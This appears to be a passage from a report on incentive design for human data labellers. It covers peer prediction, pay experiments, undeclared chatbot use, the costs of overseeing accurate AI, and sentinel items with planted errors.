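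Liu and Chen, in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, developed a similar rule for two-choice labels. They train a classifier on other people's labels, correct for labelling errors and score each label against the classifier's prediction. Most items then need only one labeller. They can also adapt the rule so that giving constant answers or reversing all the labels is not an equilibrium. The rule requires labels that a classifier can predict better than chance, and in their main model all labellers have the same error rates. Like the person who recognised the Iberian lynx, a labeller who notices something the classifier has not learned to recognise may still lose money for reporting it.

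### Tests on people

Miller and colleagues argued that people would probably settle on the honest equilibrium, because raters often can't communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (2014), the first controlled test of this prediction, did not support it. Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited almost 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk for a game about Halloween sweets. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from a house whose type nobody knew, then told a clown which they had. Sweets from the same house were more likely to match, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had.

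In four versions of the game, groups of three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds, and pay depended on how each player's claims compared with the others':

| Payment rule | Games that settled on a coordinated answer | Games that settled on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saying "M&M's" pays best | About 46% | About 5% |
| Either unanimous answer pays equally well, and more than the truth | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
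| Unanimous answers are not an equilibrium | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Unanimous answers pay much less than the truth | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules stopped most groups from coordinating, but didn't make them honest. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds told the truth in every round. Under the peer rules, the comparable figures were 15% in the first version, 20% in the third and 16% in the fourth.

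This doesn't show that flat pay is better for labelling. Telling the truth in the game took no more effort than lying, whereas an honest label requires someone to read the response. Players also kept the same partners throughout and saw summaries of their past claims, which made coordination easier than it would be for labellers matched at random. The flat-pay group had no partners to watch, so pay was not the only difference between the groups. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better where honesty takes effort. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* cites a study from the same year in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. The experiment also did not test correlated agreement.

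In an experiment published in 2025 by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, getting information did take effort. Participants had to identify which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and could draw a marble from it only by completing an extra unpaid task. Some received flat pay, some bet on the truth, and others made bets whose value depended on other participants' choices. People making these peer bets did significantly more extra tasks than those on flat pay, but fewer than those betting on the truth. People who did more tasks also chose more accurately. This is the most relevant evidence for labelling because the researchers explained the payments in full without hinting that honesty was the best strategy. In a second study, the same kind of bet increased admissions of breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%, but participants said they understood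 it less well than the alternative. A closely related betting rule had no effect on truthfulness in a separate 2025 experiment.

Trials of the peer truth serum in a class that graded its own work and among online workers found small but significant improvements. Results for the Bayesian truth serum look stronger. In one experiment, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, people making real donations gave 44%, and people asked hypothetically under the truth serum said 47%. But in most of these studies, the researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and points out that it tests whether people believe the claim. Honesty is sure to pay best only if everyone else is honest and the theory's assumptions hold, so the claim may also be false, and people who label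 every day would have many chances to find that out.

Researchers have mostly tested newer rules on data rather than on paid people. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes a rule for rankings, which could suit buyers who ask labellers to put several responses in order. In simulations, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given payment. The paper also calculated payments for existing human rankings of ten kinds of sushi, but the people who made those rankings weren't working under the rule, so the results can't show how they would have responded to it.

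### Occasional checks against the truth

A buyer who can verify even a few labels may not need peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, consider a rule that sometimes pays labellers by how well they agree with a trusted evaluator and otherwise pays them regardless of their labels. They find that this rule gives stronger guarantees, with fewer trusted evaluations, than a large set of peer-prediction rules that also use such evaluations.

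Peer payments give labellers something to gain from coordinating, so the trusted checks have to outweigh that gain as well as the cost of effort. If the unchecked items pay a flat amount, the checks only have to outweigh the cost of effort, and labellers can ignore what the others do. In the harmful-response example, a buyer who checks one item in 20, with half the checked items harmful, needs a bonus of $10 for each right answer. Careful work costs $24 an hour on average, whether or not the other labellers collude.

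Dasgupta and Ghosh argued instead in 2013 that random checks waste too much effort at the scale needed to motivate people. That depends on what a check costs. At $10 for each verified answer, checking three items an hour would add $30 to the $24, for a total of $54, still about half the cost of the peer truth serum. At $50, the total would be $174, and the peer truth serum would be cheaper as long as labellers did not collude.

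Checks also require an evaluator whose answer can reasonably be treated as correct. When the choice between two chatbot responses is close, an expert's verdict may be just another preference. A labeller paid to match it then has the same reason to hide a minority view as one paid to match a peer.

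## Paying labellers who work with AI suggestions

Many labellers now see an AI system's answer before they give their own. In pre-labelling, the buyer's model proposes a label, such as a box around a pedestrian or a judgment that a response is harmful, and the labeller accepts or corrects it. Other labellers consult a chatbot themselves, often against the rules. In both cases, a labeller can submit a plausible answer with almost no work, and a buyer who pays for accuracy may not be able to tell that labeller from a careful one.

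Showing annotators a model's suggestions changes their labels, even when they are free to disagree. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on subjective tasks with 410 annotators. Those who saw suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, but they felt more confident, and they accepted so many suggestions that the mix of labels moved towards the model's. Grading models against these labels raised their F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, by up to 0.56 for some labels.

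Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), however, found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, which is a problem for a buyer who pays them to catch its mistakes.

### Labellers who use AI without saying so

Estimates of undeclared AI use vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task, which chatbots do well. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. Copy-and-paste patterns and participants' own admissions suggested that 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk used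 AI.

The newest figures come from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, and that share did not detectably rise over more than three years. About 68% of the workers had submitted such an answer at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

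The estimate may be too high because these workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low because three-quarters of them also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. Most Prolific studies also differ from labelling contracts. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, so the rate could well be higher in expert labelling, but nobody has published a comparable figure.

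The little evidence available comes from labellers themselves. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects. One reported seeing people use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

Paying labellers by their accuracy on gold questions can make the problem worse. In the worked example, a careful labeller is right 90% of the time and nets $12.60 an hour under the $4 bonus. A labeller who pastes each item into a chatbot that is right 95% of the time nets $22.80, if pasting takes no effort. The buyer gets more accurate labels, but could have got them directly from the chatbot for almost nothing. For preference labels, the buyer also loses the human opinion they were paying for.

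Buyers who ban AI therefore have to detect it, which they do badly. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI use. They relied most on writing style and unusual speed as signs. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took, if anything, longer than the others. Cox obtained an internal document instructing reviewers not to use detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead.

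Penalties are just as uneven. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 39% rejected submissions, 16% withheld pay and 30% did nothing. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid Prolific workers for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions visibly banned AI and the researcher had decided whether to pay. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which have no writing style to examine.

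Making AI harder to use doesn't make people careful. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to roughly 28%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

### Why better AI makes care more expensive

Buyers who supply the AI suggestions themselves don't need to ban AI, but they still need people to check the suggestions. The rarer an AI system's errors, the more a firm has to pay people to keep looking for them, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

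Suppose the AI in the worked example suggests the right label 95% of the time, and a careful labeller catches 80% of its errors. Care then raises accuracy from 95% to 99%. If care still costs $0.15 an item, a bonus for each right answer has to satisfy:

$$\text{bonus} \times (0.99 - 0.95) \geq 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{bonus} \geq 3.75$$

A careful labeller collects this bonus on 99% of items, so expected pay is about $3.71 an item, or $223 an hour. The floor for this work is $0.20 an item. Almost all of the pay is rent, because a labeller who accepts every suggestion unread would collect $3.56 an item. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, care raises accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%, and expected pay rises to about $18.71 an item. As before, checking fewer items doesn't lower the cost.

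A buyer may then prefer a worse AI system. Suppose each wrong label costs the buyer $100:

| Arrangement | Expected pay per item | Expected cost of errors per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a 5% error rate, no labeller | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| AI with a 5% error rate, careful labeller | $3.71 | $1.00 | $4.71 |
| AI with a 10% error rate, careful labeller | $1.84 | $2.00 | $3.84 |

The AI that makes twice as many mistakes is the cheapest choice, because its mistakes are common enough to be worth looking for. Wharton lists choosing a less accurate AI as one of a firm's three options. The other two are limiting or delaying its use of AI, and relying on AI alone. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already shown that an employer who wants human effort may invest less in making AI reliable. *Artificial Intelligence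 and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect on rents in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

It helps if the buyer can tell where the AI is likely to fail. If all its errors fell within a known tenth of the items, the AI would be wrong on half of those, and accuracy pay for checking them would cost only about $0.34 each. Similarly, the best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found automates the cases where the AI is confident and leaves people to decide the rest. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which a uniform bonus could misdirect people's effort, while a bonus aimed at cases where human input was most valuable improved accuracy. None of these methods helps with errors that the AI makes confidently.

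### Two theorems on incentive collapse

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of the paradox. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*. A labeller who makes effort *e*, at cost *c*(*e*), catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), and otherwise submits the AI's answer. The label is therefore right with probability:

$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

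Pay *W* cannot be negative and depends only on chance and on which of the labeller's answers are right. Pay schemes that fit this description include payment for each right answer, random checks, ordinary gold questions and pass marks.

The first theorem concerns linear rules, such as a fixed bonus for each right answer, and labellers who don't mind risk. To sustain more than some minimum effort, expected pay must satisfy:

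$$\mathbb{E}[W] \geq \frac{C}{p}$$

*C* is a constant that depends on the minimum effort. A little more effort raises the chance of a right answer by *p* times the improvement in catching errors, so halving *p* halves the reward for effort, and the buyer has to double the bonus to restore it.

The second theorem covers any rule based on accuracy under which another right answer never lowers pay. It also allows for labellers who dislike risk:

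$$\mathbb{E}[W] \geq \mu^{-1}\left(C \log \frac{1}{p}\right)$$

Here *μ* converts pay into its value to the labeller, and *μ*⁻¹ converts that value back into money. The bound grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but it can do so very slowly. When *p* falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows fiftyfold, while log(1/*p*) slightly more than doubles.

The proof of the second theorem also requires a single rule to keep working at every error rate, so it doesn't cover a buyer who changes the rule as the AI improves. Such a buyer can do much better than linear pay by pooling checks. The table compares linear pay with a rule that checks ten items in a batch of 100 and pays one bonus if all ten are right, with the bonus recalculated for each error rate:

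| AI error rate | Pay per item, bonus for each right answer | Pay per item, one bonus if all ten checks are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.71 | $0.44 |
| 1% | $18.71 | $1.94 |
| 0.1% | $187.46 | $18.81 |

Pooling cuts the cost by around nine-tenths, but as the AI gets better, the cost still grows about as fast as it would without pooling. To stop this, the buyer has to pool more checks as the AI improves. With a 1% error rate, a batch of 1,000 items with 100 checks would cost only $0.27 an item, but 18% of careful labellers would receive nothing for nearly 17 hours of work.

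Paying labellers based on how their answers compare with other labellers' doesn't solve the problem either, because two people who accept every suggestion always agree, even when the AI is wrong.

### Sentinel items

Yin and colleagues' solution is to create errors for labellers to find. A sentinel item is one where the buyer knows the right answer and deliberately shows a wrong suggestion. The labeller earns a bonus *b* for each sentinel they correct. If each item has a probability *ρ* of being a sentinel, the labeller's best level of effort satisfies:

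$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

The left side is the expected reward for a little more effort, and the right side is its cost. The AI's error rate doesn't appear, so improving the AI doesn't weaken the incentive.

Applying this rule to the worked example (a calculation that Yin and colleagues don't make) brings pay back to the floor. If one item in ten is a sentinel and a careful labeller catches 80% of them, the bonus has to satisfy:

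$$0.1 \times b \times 0.8 \geq 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \geq 1.875$$

A careful labeller expects to earn $0.15 an item in bonuses, which just covers the effort. A base payment of $0.05 covers the outside option and brings expected pay to $0.20 an item, or $12 an hour, whether the AI's error rate is 5% or 0.1%.

This also removes the labeller's rent, because someone who accepts every suggestion never earns a bonus. The buyer in the earlier table would pay $0.20 an item and lose $1 to errors, for a total of $1.20. The buyer would then have no reason to want a worse AI system.

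A tenth of the labels are for sentinels, items whose answers the buyer already knows, so each useful label costs $0.22, plus the cost of preparing the sentinels. Sentinels make it affordable to motivate labellers, but each correction is still expensive because most of the AI's suggestions are right. If the AI is wrong on 5% of items, the buyer spends about $5 on labelling for every mistake that a careful labeller fixes. At an error rate of 0.1%, the buyer spends about $250.

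The rent disappears completely only because care in this example is all or nothing. If labellers can choose to check only some of the items, and their cost rises with the square of the share they check, the bonus has to double to get them to check every item. Expected pay is then $0.30 an item, of which $0.10 is rent. Yin and colleagues use the same kind of cost in their experiments, so their labellers also expect bonuses worth twice the cost of their effort.

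### The reported savings

The experiments apply sentinels to statistical estimation. The buyer estimates a quantity from AI predictions and a limited number of human labels, and chooses which items to send to people, how often to use sentinels and how large to make the bonus. Yin and colleagues compared their method with three existing ones on a Pew survey about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election and on a dataset about protein structure. Their method reached the same precision with about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins.

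The savings come from simulated labellers with the effort costs and catch rates that the theory assumes, so they show what the method would achieve if people behaved that way. In a further test, the simulated labellers made only 25–75% of the effort that the buyer expected, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. The result therefore depends less on the buyer's exact assumptions, but the test doesn't show that real people would respond to sentinels at all.

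### Ways around the rule

Sentinels work only if labellers cannot tell them from ordinary items. The buyer can create them by altering the AI's suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce odd-looking mistakes. The buyer can also reuse genuine AI errors that people corrected in the past. These look more natural, but a very accurate AI system makes few of them, and labellers may easily recognise errors from an older model.

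Yin and colleagues point out that sentinels don't need perfect disguises, because the incentive depends on how likely the labeller thinks it is that an ordinary-looking item is a sentinel. But if labellers can recognise some sentinels, some of the rent returns. If labellers in the worked example can spot half the sentinels at a glance, the bonus has to rise from $1.88 to $3.56, which raises expected pay from $12 to about $17 an hour. If they can spot all of them, no bonus works, as with gold questions.

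A labeller can also ask a second AI system to check the first. If the second system catches planted errors as well as a careful person would, the labeller earns the full $12 an hour without reading anything. The buyer may still get many of the real errors corrected, but not the errors that both systems make, which are the ones a person is most needed to catch.

On two-choice items, reversing every suggestion is an even simpler trick. A labeller who does this gets every sentinel right but most of the ordinary items wrong. Under the rule above, they would net $14.25 an hour, compared with $3 for a careful labeller. The model leaves this trick out because its labellers can only accept a suggestion or correct it.

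The buyer can prevent this by pairing each sentinel with a known item where the suggestion is right, and paying only if the labeller gets both right. With three pairs an hour, a payment of about $5.45 a pair makes careful work at least as good for the labeller as accepting every suggestion, reversing every suggestion or choosing at random. Expected pay is then $13.09 an hour, which is still close to the floor.

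Known items with right suggestions would also discourage labellers from changing suggestions that are already right. The model assumes that careful labellers never change a right suggestion to a wrong one. If they did so 1% of the time, care would still raise accuracy by about three percentage points when the AI's error rate is 5%, but would slightly lower it when the error rate is 1%.

### What labellers know, and how they differ

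In the model, labellers know the bonus, the share of sentinels, the AI's error rate and how much effort helps. Real labellers have to work much of this out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how mistaken beliefs about an AI system's ability affect the effort people make. Sentinels could distort those beliefs, because an AI with a 5% error rate appears to be wrong 14.5% of the time when a tenth of the items are sentinels.

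Telling labellers that about one suggestion in ten is a sentinel, meaning it is deliberately wrong, would give them a reason to look for errors. It also makes the practice easier to defend, because labellers have then agreed to a test, even though they don't know which items belong to it. Keeping the sentinels secret would deceive labellers. Yin and colleagues recommend transparent policies, fair wages and respect for labellers' autonomy. The buyer also has to keep the false suggestions out of the finished data, because even a careful labeller misses one in five of them.

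Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all labellers as alike. Suppose some labellers in the worked example find checking more tedious, at a cost of $0.25 an item. With the $1.88 bonus, they would accept the job but approve every suggestion without checking it. A bonus large enough to make them careful would raise everyone's pay to $0.30 an item, and labellers whose cost is $0.15 would earn a rent of $0.10.

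Sentinels also require a suggestion that is definitely wrong, so for preference labels they, like gold questions, can use only comparisons with a clear winner. Labellers who check those comparisons carefully may still follow the AI on close ones.

### Whether the model makes the work worth accepting

Yin and colleagues' model accounts for incentive compatibility but not individual rationality. Labellers choose how much effort to make, but they have no outside option and cannot refuse the work. They receive a fixed fee *w*₀ for each item plus any bonus, and the buyer takes this fee as given.

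Whether anyone would accept therefore depends on the fee, *w*₀. In one solved case, where the share of sentinels is fixed, the best bonus is √*w*₀/*ρ*. The labeller then expects bonuses equal to the fee, but the effort offsets half their value, leaving a net payoff of 1.5 times the fee. Individual rationality holds if the outside option is worth no more than that, which the model does not guarantee.

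The same gap appears in the worked example if the buyer drops the $0.05 base. The sentinel bonus still makes careful work as good for the labeller as accepting every suggestion, but both now leave the labeller with nothing after effort, compared with $3 an hour elsewhere. Labellers would therefore turn down the job if the buyer copied only the bonus condition.

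## What experiments on pay and label quality have found

Payment rules built on individual rationality (IR) and incentive compatibility (IC) rest on the assumptions that better pay attracts more work and that labellers take more care when careful work earns them more. Most of the classic experiments on these assumptions ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk between 2009 and 2017, with tasks that took minutes and often paid cents. The amounts are out of date, but the results still help explain which features of a payment rule people respond to.

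### Higher pay, with no bonus for quality

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera images back in order. The images were two seconds apart, so the task was hard when traffic was slow. The experiment had three pay levels and varied the difficulty, according to *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, a Penn Gazette report on a lecture by Watts. People who were paid more did more of the task, but they were no more accurate.

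Both results fit the theory if workers were paid a fixed amount for each completed task. Higher pay then makes another task worth doing but rewards careful and careless work equally. The Penn Gazette mentions a bonus for accuracy, which would make the result harder to explain. But *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes the payments as fixed.

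Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate, which paid for every task, with a quota, which paid only for a completed bundle. According to *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, workers put in more effort and completed more tasks under the quota. A quota gives workers a strong reason to finish a bundle, because they earn nothing for it until they complete the last task.

A later experiment found that flat pay can improve quality after all. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues had 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the job for $0.50 before hearing about any extra pay, so the extra pay could not affect who took the job. Some then learned that they would get another $1 however many mistakes they found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers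 offered nothing extra.

Fear of rejection probably explains this. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work they consider poor, and each refusal also lowers the worker's approval rating, which can shut them out of other jobs. Ho and colleagues removed this fear for half the workers by promising to pay anyone who found at least one mistake. The promise lowered the average number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional $1 bonus.

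Ho and colleagues therefore add workers' beliefs to the usual model. A worker chooses the quality *q* that maximises:

$$p \times \Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b \times \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is the cost of producing work of quality *q*. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about whether the buyer will pay. In the standard model, the base payment is certain, so raising it doesn't affect quality.

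Suppose the labeller in the worked example earns a flat hourly rate and is sure that the buyer will accept careful work, but thinks the buyer might reject an hour of guesses. At $12 an hour, taking care is worth the $9 of effort only if the labeller thinks the chance of rejection is at least 75%. At $24 an hour, that threshold falls to 37.5%. Higher flat pay can therefore improve quality, but only because labellers think they could lose that pay by guessing.

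This may also explain why earlier studies found no effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that some of them used tasks that people did well even for low pay, and that the instructions in Mason and Watts's experiment may have changed workers' beliefs about what the buyer would accept. They did not repeat the earlier tasks to test these explanations. Similarly, Herbst's typists on Prolific may have produced no more after a surprise raise because they did not expect anyone to reject their work, although they may already have been typing as fast as they could.

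The fear of rejection also reduces how much work people do. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped, many were worried about the quality of their work. Some feared rejection, and others did fewer tasks at first to find out whether an unfamiliar buyer would pay. The risk of losing pay made further work less attractive to these workers, as IR predicts.

Ho and colleagues' next experiment also tested whether higher pay attracts more people. They recruited workers who agreed to hear about future tasks, randomly divided 800 of them into four groups, and invited each group to a differently paid version of the same job. The job was to say whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Offering $1.50 instead of $0.50 produced more correct answers, but the groups did not differ detectably in how many people finished. This is consistent with the low elasticity that Dube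 and colleagues found on the same platform, although people who had signed up for invitations may have been unusually keen to work.

### Bonuses for good work

In the proofreading experiment, a third group could earn the extra $1 only by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They too found 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus, but they earned $0.97 on average, while those given the $1 unconditionally earned $1.50. Each additional mistake found therefore cost the buyer about 36 cents with the quality bonus and 77 cents with flat pay. In the image task, workers who could earn $1 for getting 80% of the pairs right did better than every other group, including those guaranteed the same $1.50.

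Pass marks of 25% and 75% had similar estimated effects in a further proofreading experiment with 585 workers. The 75% mark raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.2 and the 25% mark by 1.1, although the second result was only marginally significant. A 100% mark produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought they couldn't reach it.

Ho and colleagues also told one group to find at least five mistakes. This is roughly the same target as 25%, since each article had 20 mistakes, but workers did not know that. Those with the fixed target found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those with the 25% target, and so about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. This fits the theory that people who know exactly what a lenient pass mark is will work only hard enough to reach it. But the fixed-target group did not stop reading earlier than the 25% group, so there may be another explanation.

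The size of the bonus helps explain why several results conflict. Shaw, Horton and Chen's *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes and found little difference in accuracy between most of them, but the performance bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Yin, Chen and Sun tested much larger bonuses relative to base pay. Their workers had to either click a target more than 400 times in three minutes or find five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for success, and the size of the bonus had no detectable effect on either task.

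| Experiment | Base pay | Bonus | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw, Horton and Chen | $0.30 | $0.03 | Little, in most schemes |
| Ho and colleagues, proofreading | $0.50 | $0.05 | Little or none |
| Ho and colleagues, proofreading | $0.50 | $0.50 or $1 | Workers found more mistakes |
| Yin, Chen and Sun | $0.01 | $0.04 to $0.32 | No detectable difference between bonuses |

Ho and colleagues tested different bonus sizes on 451 workers and estimate that raising the bonus by $1 led workers to find 1.4 more mistakes, with diminishing returns. They suggest that even the smallest bonus in Yin, Chen and Sun's experiment may have been enough to get people's best effort. Every worker in that experiment could earn a bonus, so it can't show whether offering one helped.

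This explanation is only partly convincing. Four cents is large compared with a base of one cent, but for three minutes of clicking it comes to 80 cents an hour. If workers weighed money against effort as the theory assumes, 32 cents should have motivated them more. Another possibility is that the bonus was out of reach for many of them, since workers averaged fewer than 400 clicks.

Shaw and colleagues found that workers were more accurate under two schemes that tied pay to other workers' answers, one of which penalised people who disagreed with their peers. Having to predict what others would say may have made people think harder. But a single short experiment can't show whether the benefit would last once workers learned to coordinate, as players did in Gao and colleagues' later tests of peer prediction.

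### When more effort doesn't help

A bonus can improve quality only on tasks where more effort leads to better work, which Ho and colleagues call "effort-responsive". To identify these tasks, they compared how long workers without a bonus spent on a task with how well those workers did. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in the image task.

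In two other tasks, time spent was not significantly related to quality, and bonuses had little or no effect. In the first, 220 workers transcribed handwriting. Those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little room to improve. On the harder of two images, accuracy was 92.3% without a bonus and 93.5% with a $1 bonus, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. In the second, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, which left plenty of room to improve, but offering a bonus at any of three pass marks made no detectable difference, apparently because workers couldn't make out the words however hard they tried.

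The theory predicts this. If care in the worked example raised accuracy by one percentage point instead of 40, the bonus for each correct checked item would have to be $150 instead of $3.75. A buyer whose task benefits so little from care would do better to look for more skilled labellers.

Ho and colleagues recommend that buyers run a small trial with fixed pay and see whether people who spend longer do better. This is cheap, but the results can be misleading because skilled people may do better work in less time, which would hide the benefit of effort. The trial also requires a measure of quality, which is often missing for preference labels.

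People also differ in how much they respond to bonuses. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites research in which bonuses improved the work of moderately engaged people but had little effect on those who were very engaged or not engaged at all. An average effect can therefore hide the fact that some people would have worked carefully without the bonus and that others don't improve with it.

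### Anchors and beliefs about fair pay

Although the size of the bonus had no detectable effect in Yin, Chen and Sun's experiment, changes in it did. Each worker did two tasks of the same type, and the bonus could rise, fall or stay the same for the second. The table compares groups that had the same bonus for the first task, and shows how much more or less the average worker's performance changed between tasks when the bonus changed:

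| Change in bonus | Compared with | Clicks | Differences found, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 32 cents | 4 cents both times | +49 | +0.30 |
| From 32 to 4 cents | 32 cents both times | −64 | −0.76 |

IC could explain these results, because the groups had different bonuses for the second task. A stricter test compares workers who had the same second bonus but different first bonuses. In the standard model, the first bonus should not affect work on the second task. Among workers whose second bonus was 4 cents, those who had started on 32 cents made 36 fewer clicks and found 0.62 fewer differences than those who had started on 4 cents. Workers whose bonus had risen to 32 cents did better than those who had started on 32 cents, but these gains were smaller and not clearly distinguishable from chance.

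Yin, Chen and Sun attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the first one we see. People may treat the first payment as the fair rate for a task and put in less effort if a later one is lower. Mason and Watts found something similar in 2009 when they asked workers what the job should pay. Workers consistently named more than they had received, and those who had been paid more named higher amounts. Watts said in Scientific American's *Online Social Science* that the main effect of higher pay was to raise what people thought they should earn.

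Anchoring may explain why groups on different pay often do equally good work, since each group judges its pay by a different standard. It also gives buyers a reason not to cut rates, since the labellers who stay may work less carefully. However, the experiment lasted only two tasks, and workers may adjust to lower pay over time. Yin, Chen and Sun also kept only the workers who could correctly say whether their bonus had changed, about four-fifths of those who took part, so the results apply to people who notice such changes.

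Evidence on surprise raises is mixed. In a 2014 experiment, Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra hired people on the freelance marketplace oDesk for about three hours. Those who expected $3 an hour and then received a raise to $4 did better work than those hired at either rate without a raise. In the image task by Ho and colleagues, however, a surprise $1 improved quality no more than announcing the full $1.50 in advance. The jobs in that experiment took less than nine minutes on average, which may be too short for gratitude to matter.

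Ye, You and Robert (2017), in *When Does More Money Work*, measured beliefs about fairness directly. They offered 152 US workers either $0.40 or $1 for a session expected to last eight minutes, equivalent to $3 or $7.50 an hour. Workers clicked a moving target for two minutes, took a test of whether they had read the instructions, and then rated how fair the pay was and how satisfied they felt.

The higher-paid group rated the fairness of their pay 3.59 out of 5, compared with 2.92 in the lower-paid group, and were more satisfied. But they did not perform better. After adjusting for differences in background, they made 3.6 fewer clicks than the lower-paid group, out of an average of about 147. That difference could easily be due to chance. Pay had no clear effect on the reading test either.

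Ye and colleagues nevertheless conclude that higher pay increases clicking by making the pay seem fairer, because people who rated their pay as fairer clicked more. Their estimates imply that this effect added about four clicks, or 3%, which other effects of higher pay must have cancelled out. Clicking more may also have led people to rate their pay as fairer. Workers rated fairness after finishing, and one of the three questions was whether their performance justified the pay. Someone who knew they had clicked quickly could more easily say yes. Ye and colleagues also ran the two pay levels at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

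In another experiment on fairness, d’Eon, Goh and colleagues (2019) applied theories of fair pay to workers who did a task together, and found that payments could increase effort slightly (*Paying Crowd Workers for Collaborative Work*).

Labellers' beliefs about the purpose of their work can affect how much they do and how well they do it, even when pay doesn't change. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) reports an experiment in which 2,471 people in the United States and India could label images on identical pay terms. Giving the work a meaningful purpose led people to label more images but did not significantly improve quality. Telling people that their labels would not be used lowered quality, from 65% to 61% on the stricter of two measures, but did not change how much they did. In the theory's terms, a sense of purpose lowers the cost of effort and therefore the least pay a labeller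 will accept. Developers who hide a project's purpose from labellers like Katya may have to pay more for the same work.

### Hourly pay and long-term work

The experiment by Mao and colleagues, from 2013, comes closest to comparing hourly pay with payment per item. Workers looked for planets by marking brief dips in graphs of a star's brightness. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they could measure accuracy, but pay didn't depend on it. They first ran a pilot to find rates that would produce similar hourly earnings, then randomly assigned 356 new workers to one of three payment rules:

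| Payment rule | Average hourly earnings | Time per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 seconds | 63.5% | 48.5% | 3.7 cents |
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 seconds | 66.0% | 45.4% | 3.3 cents |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 seconds | 71.3% | 49.7% | 4.6 cents |

People did more of whatever they were paid for. Those paid per mark made about 1.9 marks per graph, compared with 1.4 for the others, and more of their marks were wrong. Those paid per graph worked fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid by the minute made the most accurate marks, but each graph cost 40% more than when people were paid per graph.

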